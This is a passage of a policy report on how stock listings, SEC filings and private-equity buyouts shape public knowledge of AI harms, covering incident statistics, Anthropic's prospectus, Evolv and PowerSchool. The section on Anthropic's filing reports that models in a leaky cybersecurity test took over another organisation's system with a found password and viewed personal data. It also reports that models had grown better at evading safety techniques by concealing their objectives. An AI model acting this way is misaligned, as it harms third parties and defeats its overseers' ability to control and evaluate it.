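| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | A Tesla on Autopilot hit five police officers; Tesla had already warned of fatal accidents |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | Snapchat's chatbot posted a story of its own in August 2023; Snap added a warning about failing AI products in October |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | Meta's advertising systems kept collecting data on under-18s; Meta later removed a passage about lawsuits over user data |
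| Missed | No | No | 950 | A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and workers were hurt |

These outcomes add up to 1,901 incidents, about a fifth of the original 9,001. Most of the others dropped out because they involved no reporting company.

| Stage | Incidents | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the databases | 9,001 | 100% |
| A reporting company supplied or used the system | 2,230 | 24.8% |
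| That company had suitable filings before and after | 1,901 | 21.1% |
| The company had disclosed the type of harm by its next report | 944 | 10.5% |
| The company reported the incident itself | 33 | 0.4% |

The count falls from 2,230 to 1,901 after excluding incidents at companies that had not yet filed an annual report, incidents with no earlier risk factors to check, and recent incidents that no later report had followed. The 944 incidents include 911 covered incidents, where the company had warned of that kind of harm but did not report the event, and 33 eventually disclosed incidents, where it did report the event. Those 33 are only 1.7 per cent of the matched incidents. If a company's filings don't mention an incident, that is therefore almost no evidence that none occurred.

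### The incidents with no reporting company

Private ownership explains only part of the 6,771 incidents that involve no reporting company. In at least 1,706 of them, all cases of deliberate misuse, the records name no company. If someone clones a voice to defraud a pensioner and nobody identifies the tool, no change in securities law would produce a filing about it. Many foreign companies and public bodies, such as police forces that use face recognition, also do not file with the SEC.

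Even so, some of the companies linked to the most incidents are private. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any reporting company except Alphabet. The next private companies in the ranking are TikTok, Anthropic and X. The databases rely on news coverage, so well-known companies with many users will rank high even if their products are no more dangerous than others. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns X, have since gone public, so filings may cover more of their future incidents.

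These results give some idea of what a listing by OpenAI would add. In the first half of 2026, reporting companies had disclosed the type of harm in about three quarters of their incidents. If OpenAI matched that rate, its filings would contain a general warning for most of its incidents. But at the average rate for the whole period, it would report fewer than 2% of them as actual events. A patient or school would gain far less from a listing than the number of legal duties suggests.

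### Which harms companies disclose

Companies had disclosed the type of harm for 67 per cent of the 796 incidents in which the AI system itself failed, gave false information or came under attack, the highest share of any group. For privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use by people who relied too much on a system, the share was between 36 and 45 per cent. It was 2 per cent for the 169 incidents that damaged society more broadly, through disinformation, surveillance, harm to the news media or concentration of power. In one of these, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet did not list this type of harm in its risk factors before or after the incident.

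Companies have become more likely to disclose most kinds of harm in their filings. In 2022, they failed to disclose the type of harm in 68 per cent of incidents, compared with 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. The filings still almost never mention the broad social harms. Most companies added their AI warnings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. A company began to disclose a type of harm within a year of a similar incident involving its own systems in only 6 per cent of 972 cases. The new warnings therefore reflect general concern about AI more than lessons from a company's own failures.

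The results also differ greatly between companies. Tesla had warned in advance of the type of harm in 93 per cent of its incidents, mostly crashes involving driver assistance, compared with 44 per cent at Alphabet and 41 per cent at Meta. Eight companies produced 87 per cent of the disclosed incidents, and the other 137 had given advance warning in only 17 per cent of theirs. A small vendor of hospital software probably resembles those 137 more than it resembles Tesla. Companies also warned less often about systems they used but did not supply, which matters to anyone reading the report of a listed hospital chain.

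Companies seldom made their filings more informative after an incident. After 45 per cent of the 845 covered incidents, the company left the relevant passage unchanged, and after 44 per cent it made edits that added nothing about that type of harm. In 23 cases, the company revised the text to mention the particular technology, product or harm involved.

### How far to trust the matching

Some of these results could arise by chance, because a company that lists many risks will match many incidents. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies would have given advance warning of 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social harms, compared with 62 per cent and 1 per cent in the real data. The evidence that companies leave out social harms is therefore much stronger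 than the evidence that they choose their technical warnings with care.

A match also shows only that the company named the right type of harm. Two language models checked 94 covered incidents, and each found that the company's text described the harm in 89 of them. In nearly half, the text described it only in general terms. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as advance warning of a chatbot that made things up in long conversations. Many of these matches would fail the competitor test, so the share of incidents with a useful warning is well below 50 per cent.

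The figure for social harms depends more on how finely the researchers divided the types of harm. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms that companies had not disclosed fell from 98 to 58 per cent. When they counted a warning of any AI harm as disclosure, it fell to 33 per cent, against 20 per cent for system failures. The researchers argue that broad categories are misleading because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counts as a warning about damage to the news media. The objection is fair, and companies disclosed less about social harms than about system failures at every level of detail, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the 98 per cent figure suggests.

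The main results changed little when the researchers dated incidents by when the databases recorded them, compared different harms within the same companies, or added the suppliers of underlying models. But the databases miss incidents no journalist covered and include unproven allegations. The study also does not establish that any company broke the law, since the undisclosed risks may have been immaterial.

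### Harm to investors and harm to others

These gaps are central to a debate about what companies should have to disclose. Under financial materiality, the principle behind American securities law, a company discloses what matters to investors. Supporters argue that this eventually brings serious harm to other people into company reports, because such harm reaches investors through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Under impact materiality, a company discloses harm to other people even if it never costs the company anything. The EU requires both kinds of disclosure in sustainability reporting, an approach called double materiality. Its standards cover ten topics, including workers and consumers, but none deals specifically with AI.

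Allmendinger and colleagues favour double materiality. They argue that companies disclose harms when somebody can make them pay. People whose private data leaks can complain or sue, but nobody in particular can sue over a weakened press. Fraud also fits this explanation. In 42 per cent of fraud incidents, the company had failed to disclose that type of harm. Many fraud incidents involved scammers using a platform's AI, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Company size also matters. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because an injury in one warehouse is financially trivial to a company that large.

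The study tracked disclosures but not costs, so it cannot show whether the harms missing from the filings cost the companies nothing or whether the companies hid the costs. If companies are hiding real costs, the SEC could enforce the existing rules more strictly. If the harms cost them nothing, stricter enforcement would achieve little, and governments would have to require companies to disclose harm to others or make them pay for that harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned uses of AI.

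A practical objection to requiring more disclosure is that companies may respond with many more empty warnings. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began listing cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. A broad duty to list harms to the public could have the same effect. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest more specific AI guidance that would encourage companies to explain how they reduce their risks.

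### What Anthropic disclosed in order to list

Most evidence about lost information comes from companies that stop reporting. Anthropic is the reverse case, as it had to publish a prospectus to sell shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June and filed the public version on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate.

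The prospectus revealed the most about money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, roughly six times its cash. These figures are indirectly relevant to safety because they show that Anthropic needs revenue to grow very quickly, even though it is in no danger of running out of money soon. That need gives it a reason to release new models even when the testers want more time.

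Some of the new information was directly useful. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, summarises several events:

- The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded documents on privacy, consumer protection and product safety.
- Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft.
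- Four models had reached real computer systems during a cybersecurity test, because an error left the test environment connected to the internet. These sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours.
- In one of them, a model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. A hospital could use a detail like this to ask whether the model it depends on had gone through those tests.

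Part of the story was already known when Almazora called the test failures previously undisclosed. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) had reported on 1 September that the company had stopped some training. A private company can therefore publish bad news voluntarily. The prospectus made Anthropic's account subject to the stricter liability that comes with a public share sale.

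The warnings about future risks are harder to sort. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that they fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. The best-known warning, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", would be just as true in a competitor's prospectus, so it is nearly uninformative by the competitor test. Anthropic also gave a less dramatic but more useful warning that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions may decline as a result. A regulator who relies on the company's own tests should take this warning seriously.

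ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes two more statements about past events, one that people had got around Anthropic's safeguards and another that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. A careful reader would ask for details about both.

### What the prospectus left out

A prospectus is not designed to hold the full results of a company's safety tests, and no item of the form specifically requires them. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, separate documents released with its models that can run to more than 200 pages. Private developers can publish system cards too, and OpenAI does, so the most detailed public information about how these models behave does not depend on a stock market listing. However, listing increases the legal risk of a false statement in a system card,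 because investors who trade the shares may rely on it.

Anthropic also announced some safety news outside its SEC filings after it went public. Eleven days after its shares began trading, it said it was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Form 8-K has no item for a training delay, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the announcement in an essay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

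In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, makes the broader complaint that the company presents job losses, rogue AI agents and even catastrophe as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention in the filing of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

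A hospital would find those facts more useful than most of the 69,800 words. Chakravorti's evidence of what the prospectus leaves out is weaker. He compares it with a register of AI harms that he helped create, and his examples include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Anthropic had no obvious reason to list harms caused by other organisations' systems.

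The main reply to his criticism is that legal liability makes the narrower document more reliable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues attribute the generally high quality of annual reports to this liability, and note that the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in its 2024 financial year. A voluntary statement to the public would be easier to write and to exaggerate. But liability also encourages companies to list many warnings, because shareholders who lose money will then struggle to argue that they weren't warned. It can also discourage frankness. Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

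Readers of the prospectus disagree about which effect was stronger. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company seeking to list. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal company. Reuters, as cited by Almazora, found that the risk section had grown since a confidential draft it had seen. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company some weeks after a share sale, which may show whether its staff asked for the additions. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so a typical software vendor would probably reveal less.

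### A sorted list for any AI operator

The list below works best on two consecutive annual reports and everything filed between them. A reader can use document-comparison software to find changes in the risk factors from one year to the next, and start with those. After a buyout, the last reports filed before the company left the exchange show the kinds of information the public will lose.

If a company has never filed public reports, other companies' filings may still mention it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had published a prospectus. Few private companies have partners and investors as large as Anthropic's, so a search for a small school software vendor may find nothing.

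| Mark | What the filing contains | What it can tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for safety | A failure, recall or withdrawal, with the product and the date | Whether the reader's own version is affected |
| Useful for safety | A limit or dangerous ability that the company has observed in its own system | Which uses to restrict or test |
| Useful for safety | An investigation or lawsuit about injury, discrimination, privacy or product safety | Which court or agency may hold more documents |
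| Useful for safety | A serious cyber incident | Whether to check connected systems and data |
| Useful for safety | A change in testing, such as a suspended evaluation | Whether earlier safety assurances still hold |
| Useful for safety | A director's letter about a disagreement over how the company is run | What someone with inside knowledge objected to |
| Indirectly useful | Cash, debt and spending commitments | Whether the company can support the product, and how badly it needs new sales |
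| Indirectly useful | A contract with the supplier of the underlying model | Whose failures could also affect the product |
| Indirectly useful | An unexplained departure of a senior technical executive | Whether to ask who is now responsible |
| Indirectly useful | Bonus targets | Whether managers earn more for reliability or only for growth |
| Indirectly useful | A description of how the board oversees cybersecurity | Whom to contact, though not how well the controls work |
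| Indirectly useful | A risk that "may" occur in one report and "has" occurred in the next | Whether to ask the company what happened |
| Empty | A warning that AI may be inaccurate, biased or misused, with no system or event named | Nothing specific to this company |
| Empty | General text about competition or uncertain AI laws | Nothing about how the system behaves |
| Empty | A commitment to responsible AI with no test, threshold or named decision-maker | Nothing that an outsider can check |

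## Comparing shareholder scrutiny with oversight by private owners

Outside shareholders of a listed company can add to what the public learns from its filings. They question its managers, publish research about it, put proposals to a vote and take it to court, and the public can often read the results. A buyout replaces them with a single owner, who usually learns much more about the company but has little reason to tell anyone else.

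### How shareholders bring information out

Most large listed companies hold a call with analysts after reporting quarterly results and let anyone listen. Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, requires companies that share material information with analysts or investors to share it with the public too. If an analyst asks the scan-reading company why fewer hospitals renewed their contracts, the hospitals can hear the answer. But managers may decline to answer, and analysts mostly ask about money.

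Short sellers look harder for faults because they profit when they publish bad news and the share price falls. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. They also profit from exaggeration, so it is worth checking their documents before trusting their conclusions. A private company has no publicly traded shares to borrow, so a buyout removes the profit that pays for this research.

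Investors who sue a company over false statements must set out their case in a complaint, which is usually public and often quotes former employees. Under a 1995 federal law, they normally cannot demand the company's internal documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the suit. Most suits that get that far end in a settlement, and the documents tend to stay confidential.

Shareholders can also demand internal records directly. Delaware law lets a shareholder with a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing inspect a company's records, and go to court if the company refuses. Since a 2025 amendment, this right has mostly covered formal documents such as board minutes, but minutes can be very useful for scrutinizing safety. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, shareholders sued, using Boeing's records to argue that its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. A judge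 let the suit proceed in 2021, and it settled for $237.5 million.

Outside shareholders in private companies also have the right to inspect records. Blue Bell, a private ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 in which three people died. A shareholder used the company's board minutes to argue that the board had not regularly discussed food safety. After a full buyout, the new owner is the only shareholder, and former shareholders generally lose the right to sue on the company's behalf.

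### What the Evolv cases revealed

Evolv, a listed company, sells schools and stadiums walk-through scanners that use AI to detect weapons. Its investors first sued on 25 March 2024, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. They claimed that Evolv had overstated how well the scanners worked and counted millions in revenue from unpaid trials, as Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation* summarises.

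That October, Evolv disclosed an accounting problem. Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* put the error at $4 million to $6 million and the resulting fall in Evolv's market value at $300 million. Evolv's chief executive and finance chief lost their jobs. A fund affiliated with Hunterbrook trades on the newsroom's reporting, and it owned Evolv shares, so it stood to gain if they recovered.

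Weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The FTC also alleged that Evolv had removed negative findings from an outside test report, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*. Evolv published a 25-page version of the 52-page report that omitted concerns about the scanners' ability to detect weapons. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

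The investors settled their suit for $15 million and asked a court to approve the settlement in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reported that this was about 9 per cent of the estimated maximum damages, which implies a maximum of roughly $167 million. The money goes to people who bought shares between June 2021 and October 2024. Schools that bought scanners get none of it, but the FTC settlement let some of them cancel their contracts, which usually run for several years.

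The listing gave schools a chance to learn about investigations while they were still under way. Evolv disclosed the FTC's inquiry in October 2023 and an SEC inquiry in February 2024, so a school could have asked about them before signing a contract. However, journalists had already questioned the edited test report in 2022, and the FTC could have brought the same case against a private company. The accounting error also led to the company's leaders losing their jobs before any finding about missed weapons did.

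### Votes on AI at the largest technology companies

Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can usually place a proposal on the ballot at its annual meeting. Larger holders qualify sooner. The company must print the proposal and normally prints its reasons for opposing it. Most proposals ask for a report or a policy, and the board can decline to act on them even if a majority votes in favor.

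Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* shows that AI proposals cover subjects including child safety, misinformation, workplace monitoring and the use of AI in weapons. Support for these proposals has fallen sharply at the companies that receive the most of them. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, puts average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4 per cent in 2024, 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. Across the whole market, the average fell from 22.6 per cent in 2024 to 14.7 per cent in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proxy Season Highlights* (2025).

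The most popular AI proposal at the three companies in 2026, on how AI and data centres would affect Amazon's climate targets, received 18.4 per cent of the vote. A proposal for an AI advisory council focused on Amazon's workers received 0.001 per cent.

These results partly reflect who holds the votes. Founders control 60.8 per cent of the votes at Meta and 52.9 per cent at Alphabet, although they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data vendor, estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that all holders of ten-vote shares voted with the board.

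| AI proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without the ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

These estimates are upper limits, although the data vendor calls the method conservative, because true support among other shareholders was lower if any holders of ten-vote shares abstained or supported a proposal. Outside shareholders would therefore have rejected all four proposals even without the founders' votes. Their estimated support for equal voting rights, calculated the same way, was much higher, at about 96 per cent.

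Alphabet's printed replies mostly referred to policies it already had. It cited a board committee on risk and compliance, created in October 2025, as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. A lawsuit is a more likely reason for the committee's creation than the proposal, which the vendor suggests may have prompted the company to act before the vote. Alphabet had agreed to create the committee months earlier to settle shareholder claims over its antitrust record.

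### The SEC's plan to scrap the proposal rule

The SEC began withdrawing from disputes over shareholder proposals before it proposed to end Rule 14a-8. Its staff used to review a company's reasons for leaving a proposal off the ballot, but largely stopped for the 2026 season. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff ended the remaining reviews on 14 August 2026.

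In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed with it on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, without the usual review, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. This is one company over two years, so the missing review may not be the whole explanation, but the change fits the pattern Glass Lewis describes.

On 16 September the SEC proposed to rescind the rule entirely. Under *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026), state law and companies' own governing documents would determine the role of shareholder proposals. The SEC now believes the rule exceeds its legal authority and intrudes on state corporate law. The public can comment on the proposal for 60 days after its official publication.

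If the SEC rescinds the shareholder proposal rule, shareholders could still raise matters where state law allows it, but they might have to pay to contact other shareholders. Texas already lets listed companies based there restrict proposals to holders of $1 million or 3 per cent of the shares. The SEC plan would also make it easier for a company to vote on behalf of shareholders who returned a proxy card but gave no instruction on a proposal that the company had left off the card. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains that the company would have to describe the proposal briefly and offer a box that shareholders could tick to stop it from voting on their behalf.

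Large shareholders who write to other investors about a vote without asking for their proxies must currently file a notice on EDGAR, where outsiders can read their arguments. A companion SEC plan would abolish both the requirement and the option to file these notices, removing another public source of information.

As You Sow (2026), a group that files shareholder proposals, condemned the plan to rescind the rule, saying it would end decades of federal protection for shareholders who raise concerns about corporate risk. The SEC's supporters can reasonably reply that companies pay to handle proposals that most investors reject. Use of the rule was already falling. Shareholders voted on 334 proposals in the season that ended in June 2026, down from 627 two seasons earlier, according to *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026). People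 outside the company would mainly lose the chance to read the shareholders' question and the company's printed reply, which are available however the vote goes.

### How little power a listing can bring

Anthropic's shareholders have many of the information rights that come with a listing but very few of the usual voting rights. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each. The seven founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost every shareholder matter. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

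If a shareholder proposed that Anthropic publish a list of every safety test it suspends, and every Class A vote was in favour, the founders could still defeat the proposal with their single Class F share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use that share, its votes follow the split among the public's Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

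The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors through a single Class T share. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic describes the trust as a way to balance profit against the company's public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety.

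Giving shareholders little power is not necessarily bad for safety, because powerful investors might press Anthropic to release models sooner, and the trustees may resist that pressure. But the trustees have no general duty to publish what they learn. Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which exempts it from rules such as the requirement that most directors be independent.

Class A holders have one right that fits the company's purpose. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if directors fail to balance profit against the interests of people the company affects. Texas-based SpaceX requires a 3 per cent stake to sue on the company's behalf. That stake would cost about $37 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation used in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*.

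SpaceX also requires shareholders to take many disputes to arbitration and to give up class actions, in which investors sue as a group. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) calls this one of the most comprehensive systems of its kind. The Texas Lawbook reports that officials responsible for public pensions in New York and California objected to these terms before the listing. Arbitration is usually private, so even a successful claim might not produce a complaint or ruling that others could read.

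### Who learns what inside private equity

A private equity manager raises a fund, which usually lasts about ten years, from investors such as pension funds, insurers and university endowments. If such a fund bought the scan-reading company for $1 billion, it might pay $600 million itself and borrow $400 million through a holding company. The manager would then appoint directors, set targets for the company and plan to sell it, often within about five years.

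Suppose an update makes the software miss tumours at two hospitals. The company's engineers find the fault and tell its chief executive, who tells the board. The manager knows within days because its staff sit on that board. The fund's investors might read in their next quarterly report that a "product issue" had delayed some contract renewals. Lenders would normally hear about the fault only if it led to a major lawsuit or threatened the company's ability to repay them. The public might hear nothing unless a hospital, an employee or a regulator disclosed it.

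| Who | What they usually receive | What keeps it confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Fund manager | Monthly accounts, customer losses, serious failures and almost anything else it asks for | Directors' duties to the company, and the manager's own interest in the resale price |
| Fund investors | Quarterly valuations, short updates on each company and the fund's audited accounts | The partnership agreement |
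| Lenders | Regular accounts, checks against borrowing limits, and notice of defaults and major lawsuits | The loan agreement |
| SEC | The fund's size, borrowing and certain financial risks, on Form PF | Federal law |

Fund investors often include public bodies whose records would normally be open to anyone. Many states have exempted private fund documents from their public records laws, partly because managers threatened to turn public investors away. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital dropped the University of California as an investor in 2003 after a dispute over publishing the returns of the firm's funds. California now requires public investors to disclose how much they put into a fund, what it returned and what fees they paid, but lets them withhold the fund's agreements, its accounts and records about the companies it owns. A teacher in California can therefore find out how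 her pension fund's investment is performing, but not what the manager told the pension fund about a company whose software her school uses.

Form PF, the confidential report that private fund managers file with US regulators, is no substitute for public disclosure. Congress created this reporting system after the 2008 financial crisis so that regulators could watch for threats to the financial system. Under the thresholds that applied in 2025, managers with at least $150 million in private funds had to file the form, and those with $2 billion or more in private equity had to give extra details, including the debts of companies their funds controlled. Federal law exempts the filings from freedom of information requests, and the SEC publishes only combined statistics. The form also does not cover product failures, so even if a filing were published, a hospital could not use it to find out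 whether its software had missed tumours.

Loans also keep information private. Unlike registered bonds, they create no duty to report publicly, and the borrower gives the lender information under a confidentiality clause. Lenders have become large enough to replace the bond market for many buyouts. Elisabeth de Fontenay, a law professor at Duke University, argues that companies once accepted disclosure in return for access to the largest and cheapest source of capital. She concludes in Chicago Booth's *Is the US Economy ‘Going Dark’?* that regulators have largely ended this bargain by making private money easier to raise.

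Outsiders can learn something about a private company's finances if it has borrowed from a business development company, a fund that lends to private companies and must itself report to the SEC. The fund's regular reports list each loan with the borrower's name, the interest rate and the loan's estimated value. If the fund values a loan to the scan-reading company at 80 cents on the dollar, a hospital has good reason to ask whether its supplier is in trouble. An EDGAR search for the supplier's name can find such a loan years after the supplier has stopped filing its own reports.

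### US rules on fund managers and company owners

In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that would have required private fund managers to send investors quarterly statements on fees and performance, have their funds audited annually, and limit special treatment for favoured investors. A federal appeals court struck the rules down in June 2024, finding that the SEC had exceeded its authority. Patients and schools lost little from the ruling because the statements would have gone only to investors, who would still have had to keep most of them confidential.

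The federal register of company owners has also shrunk. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to tell the Treasury which people ultimately owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only certain foreign companies registered to do business there must still report. The register was never open to the public, and the Act exempted many large companies and regulated investment firms from the start. A hospital that wants to know who owns its supplier must usually rely on press releases and court files, or ask the supplier.

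Britain's public register often names the fund manager or a holding company it controls. In the EU, a 2022 court ruling ended general public access to ownership registers, but journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still apply for access. EU law also regulates fund managers more closely and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and borrowing. When a fund takes control of a sizeable unlisted company, its manager must tell the company and its other shareholders its plans for the business and their likely effect on jobs. None of these duties deals specifically with the safety of the company's products.

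### Britain's voluntary guidelines

In 2007, as British politicians and unions criticised large buyouts, the private equity industry asked Sir David Walker, a former banker, to write disclosure guidelines. Under the Walker Guidelines, the larger companies that private equity funds own should publish more than the law requires of private companies. After a revision in 2010, the guidelines covered companies that funds had bought from the stock market for more than £210 million, or in other deals for more than £350 million. To be covered, a company also had to earn most of its revenue in Britain and employ more than 1,000 people there.

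A company that follows the guidelines publishes its audited annual report on its website within six months of its year-end, and a shorter update midway through the year. The report names the fund that owns the company and the directors the fund appointed. It also covers the company's main risks and its environmental, employee and social matters, much as a listed company's report would. An industry-funded group with some independent members reviews compliance and can publicly name companies that fall short, but it cannot fine them.

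The thresholds make the guidelines less useful for AI than for supermarkets or care homes. A software company with 200 employees can serve hundreds of hospitals, and an American vendor may earn only a small part of its revenue in Britain. Even a company that meets the thresholds does not have to report individual failures when they happen. That company's customers would still learn more about its owner and its main risks than most American customers do after a buyout.

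### Whether one informed owner is enough

One argument for private ownership is that shareholders with small stakes have little financial reason to investigate a company's faults. Suppose that a hidden fault will cost the scan-reading company $20 million in lost contracts unless a $200,000 investigation finds it in time. A shareholder with 0.1 per cent of the company would save only $20,000, a tenth of what the investigation costs. A sole owner would save the whole $20 million, and could also see the test results, order repairs and replace the managers.

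There is good evidence that private equity owners improve business performance. Steve Kaplan, an economist at Chicago Booth who also invests in private equity funds, found in 1989 that profit margins and cash flow improved after buyouts. A later study of 3,600 deals found that productivity at the purchased companies rose by an average of 8 per cent over two years compared with similar companies. However, employment fell by 13 per cent where the buyout took a listed company private. These studies measure profits, productivity and jobs, which are weak evidence of whether a company's products became safer.

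Supporters also argue that private ownership gives managers more time to produce results. Researchers cited by Chicago Booth argue that frequent reporting encourages managers to choose projects with quick returns. A European study estimated that raising the share of companies with mandatory reporting by 10 percentage points would reduce the share of innovating firms by 3 per cent. A private company could also delay a risky release without a fall in its share price. But Anthropic delayed training its latest model less than two weeks after going public, so a listing does not rule out such decisions.

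Critics reply that an owner watches for losses to itself. Suppose the fault would cost $10 million to repair. Leaving it would do $50 million of harm to patients, but the company expects to pay only $5 million in damages. An owner who considers only its own finances will leave the fault in place, even if it is fully informed. The planned sale can make matters worse, because losses from harm discovered after five years may fall on the next owner. Close supervision can also make an owner easier to sue, an issue in the claims against Bain Capital over a data breach at PowerSchool, a school software company.

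Shareholders in a listed company would have the same financial reason to leave the fault alone, and the votes at Alphabet and Amazon suggest that few of them press for safety on behalf of others. The informed private owner may well find the fault sooner. But when shareholders investigate, sue or question managers for their own benefit, hospitals can read some of the results and act on them. A private owner can keep the same findings between itself and the company. Hospitals then depend on the owner choosing to tell them, or on a contract or regulator that can force it to.

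## Tracing what two buyouts removed from view: PowerSchool and Twitter

PowerSchool and Twitter both left the New York Stock Exchange in buyouts and then had the kind of trouble that listed companies normally discuss in their filings. PowerSchool supplies American schools with student records software and other products, including an AI assistant. In December 2024, less than three months after going private, it discovered that attackers had stolen student records. Although no AI system failed, the theft shows how news of a serious failure reaches schools when their supplier no longer reports to the SEC. Twitter, now called X, gained its chatbot, Grok, after going private, when it published no accounts.

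### PowerSchool's last months as a listed company

PowerSchool went public in July 2021. In April 2024 the short seller Spruce Point Capital Management published a report that questioned PowerSchool's compliance with state privacy laws, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *PowerSchool in Talks With Bain Capital to Go Private*. The shares fell roughly 10 per cent in the following weeks. On the next earnings call, PowerSchool's chief executive, Hardeep Gulati, did not mention the report but talked about data security, citing industry certifications and a pledge developed by a federal agency. Certifications and pledges are weak evidence that records are safe, but a school district that followed the exchange had specific questions to ask the company.

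Bain Capital, a private equity firm, agreed to buy PowerSchool that June. *What Schools Should Know About the PowerSchool Data Breach* (Peetz Stephens, 2025) puts the price at $5.6 billion. Bain took a 51 per cent stake through a holding company that owns all of PowerSchool's shares.

The table below separates documented events from allegations made by people suing PowerSchool and Bain. Judge Roger Benitez of the US District Court for the Southern District of California summarised those allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026).

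| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | PowerSchool expands its cybersecurity operations in India at Bain's direction | Alleged |
| 6 June 2024 | PowerSchool signs the buyout agreement, which it files with the SEC four days later | Documented |
| August 2024 | Someone starts entering PowerSchool's systems without permission | Alleged |
| 4 September 2024 | Intruders copy data out of the systems | Alleged |
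| 1 October 2024 | Bain completes the purchase | Documented |
| 20 December 2024 | A criminal group uses a contractor's stolen login to reach student records | Alleged, though PowerSchool confirmed the use of a compromised login |
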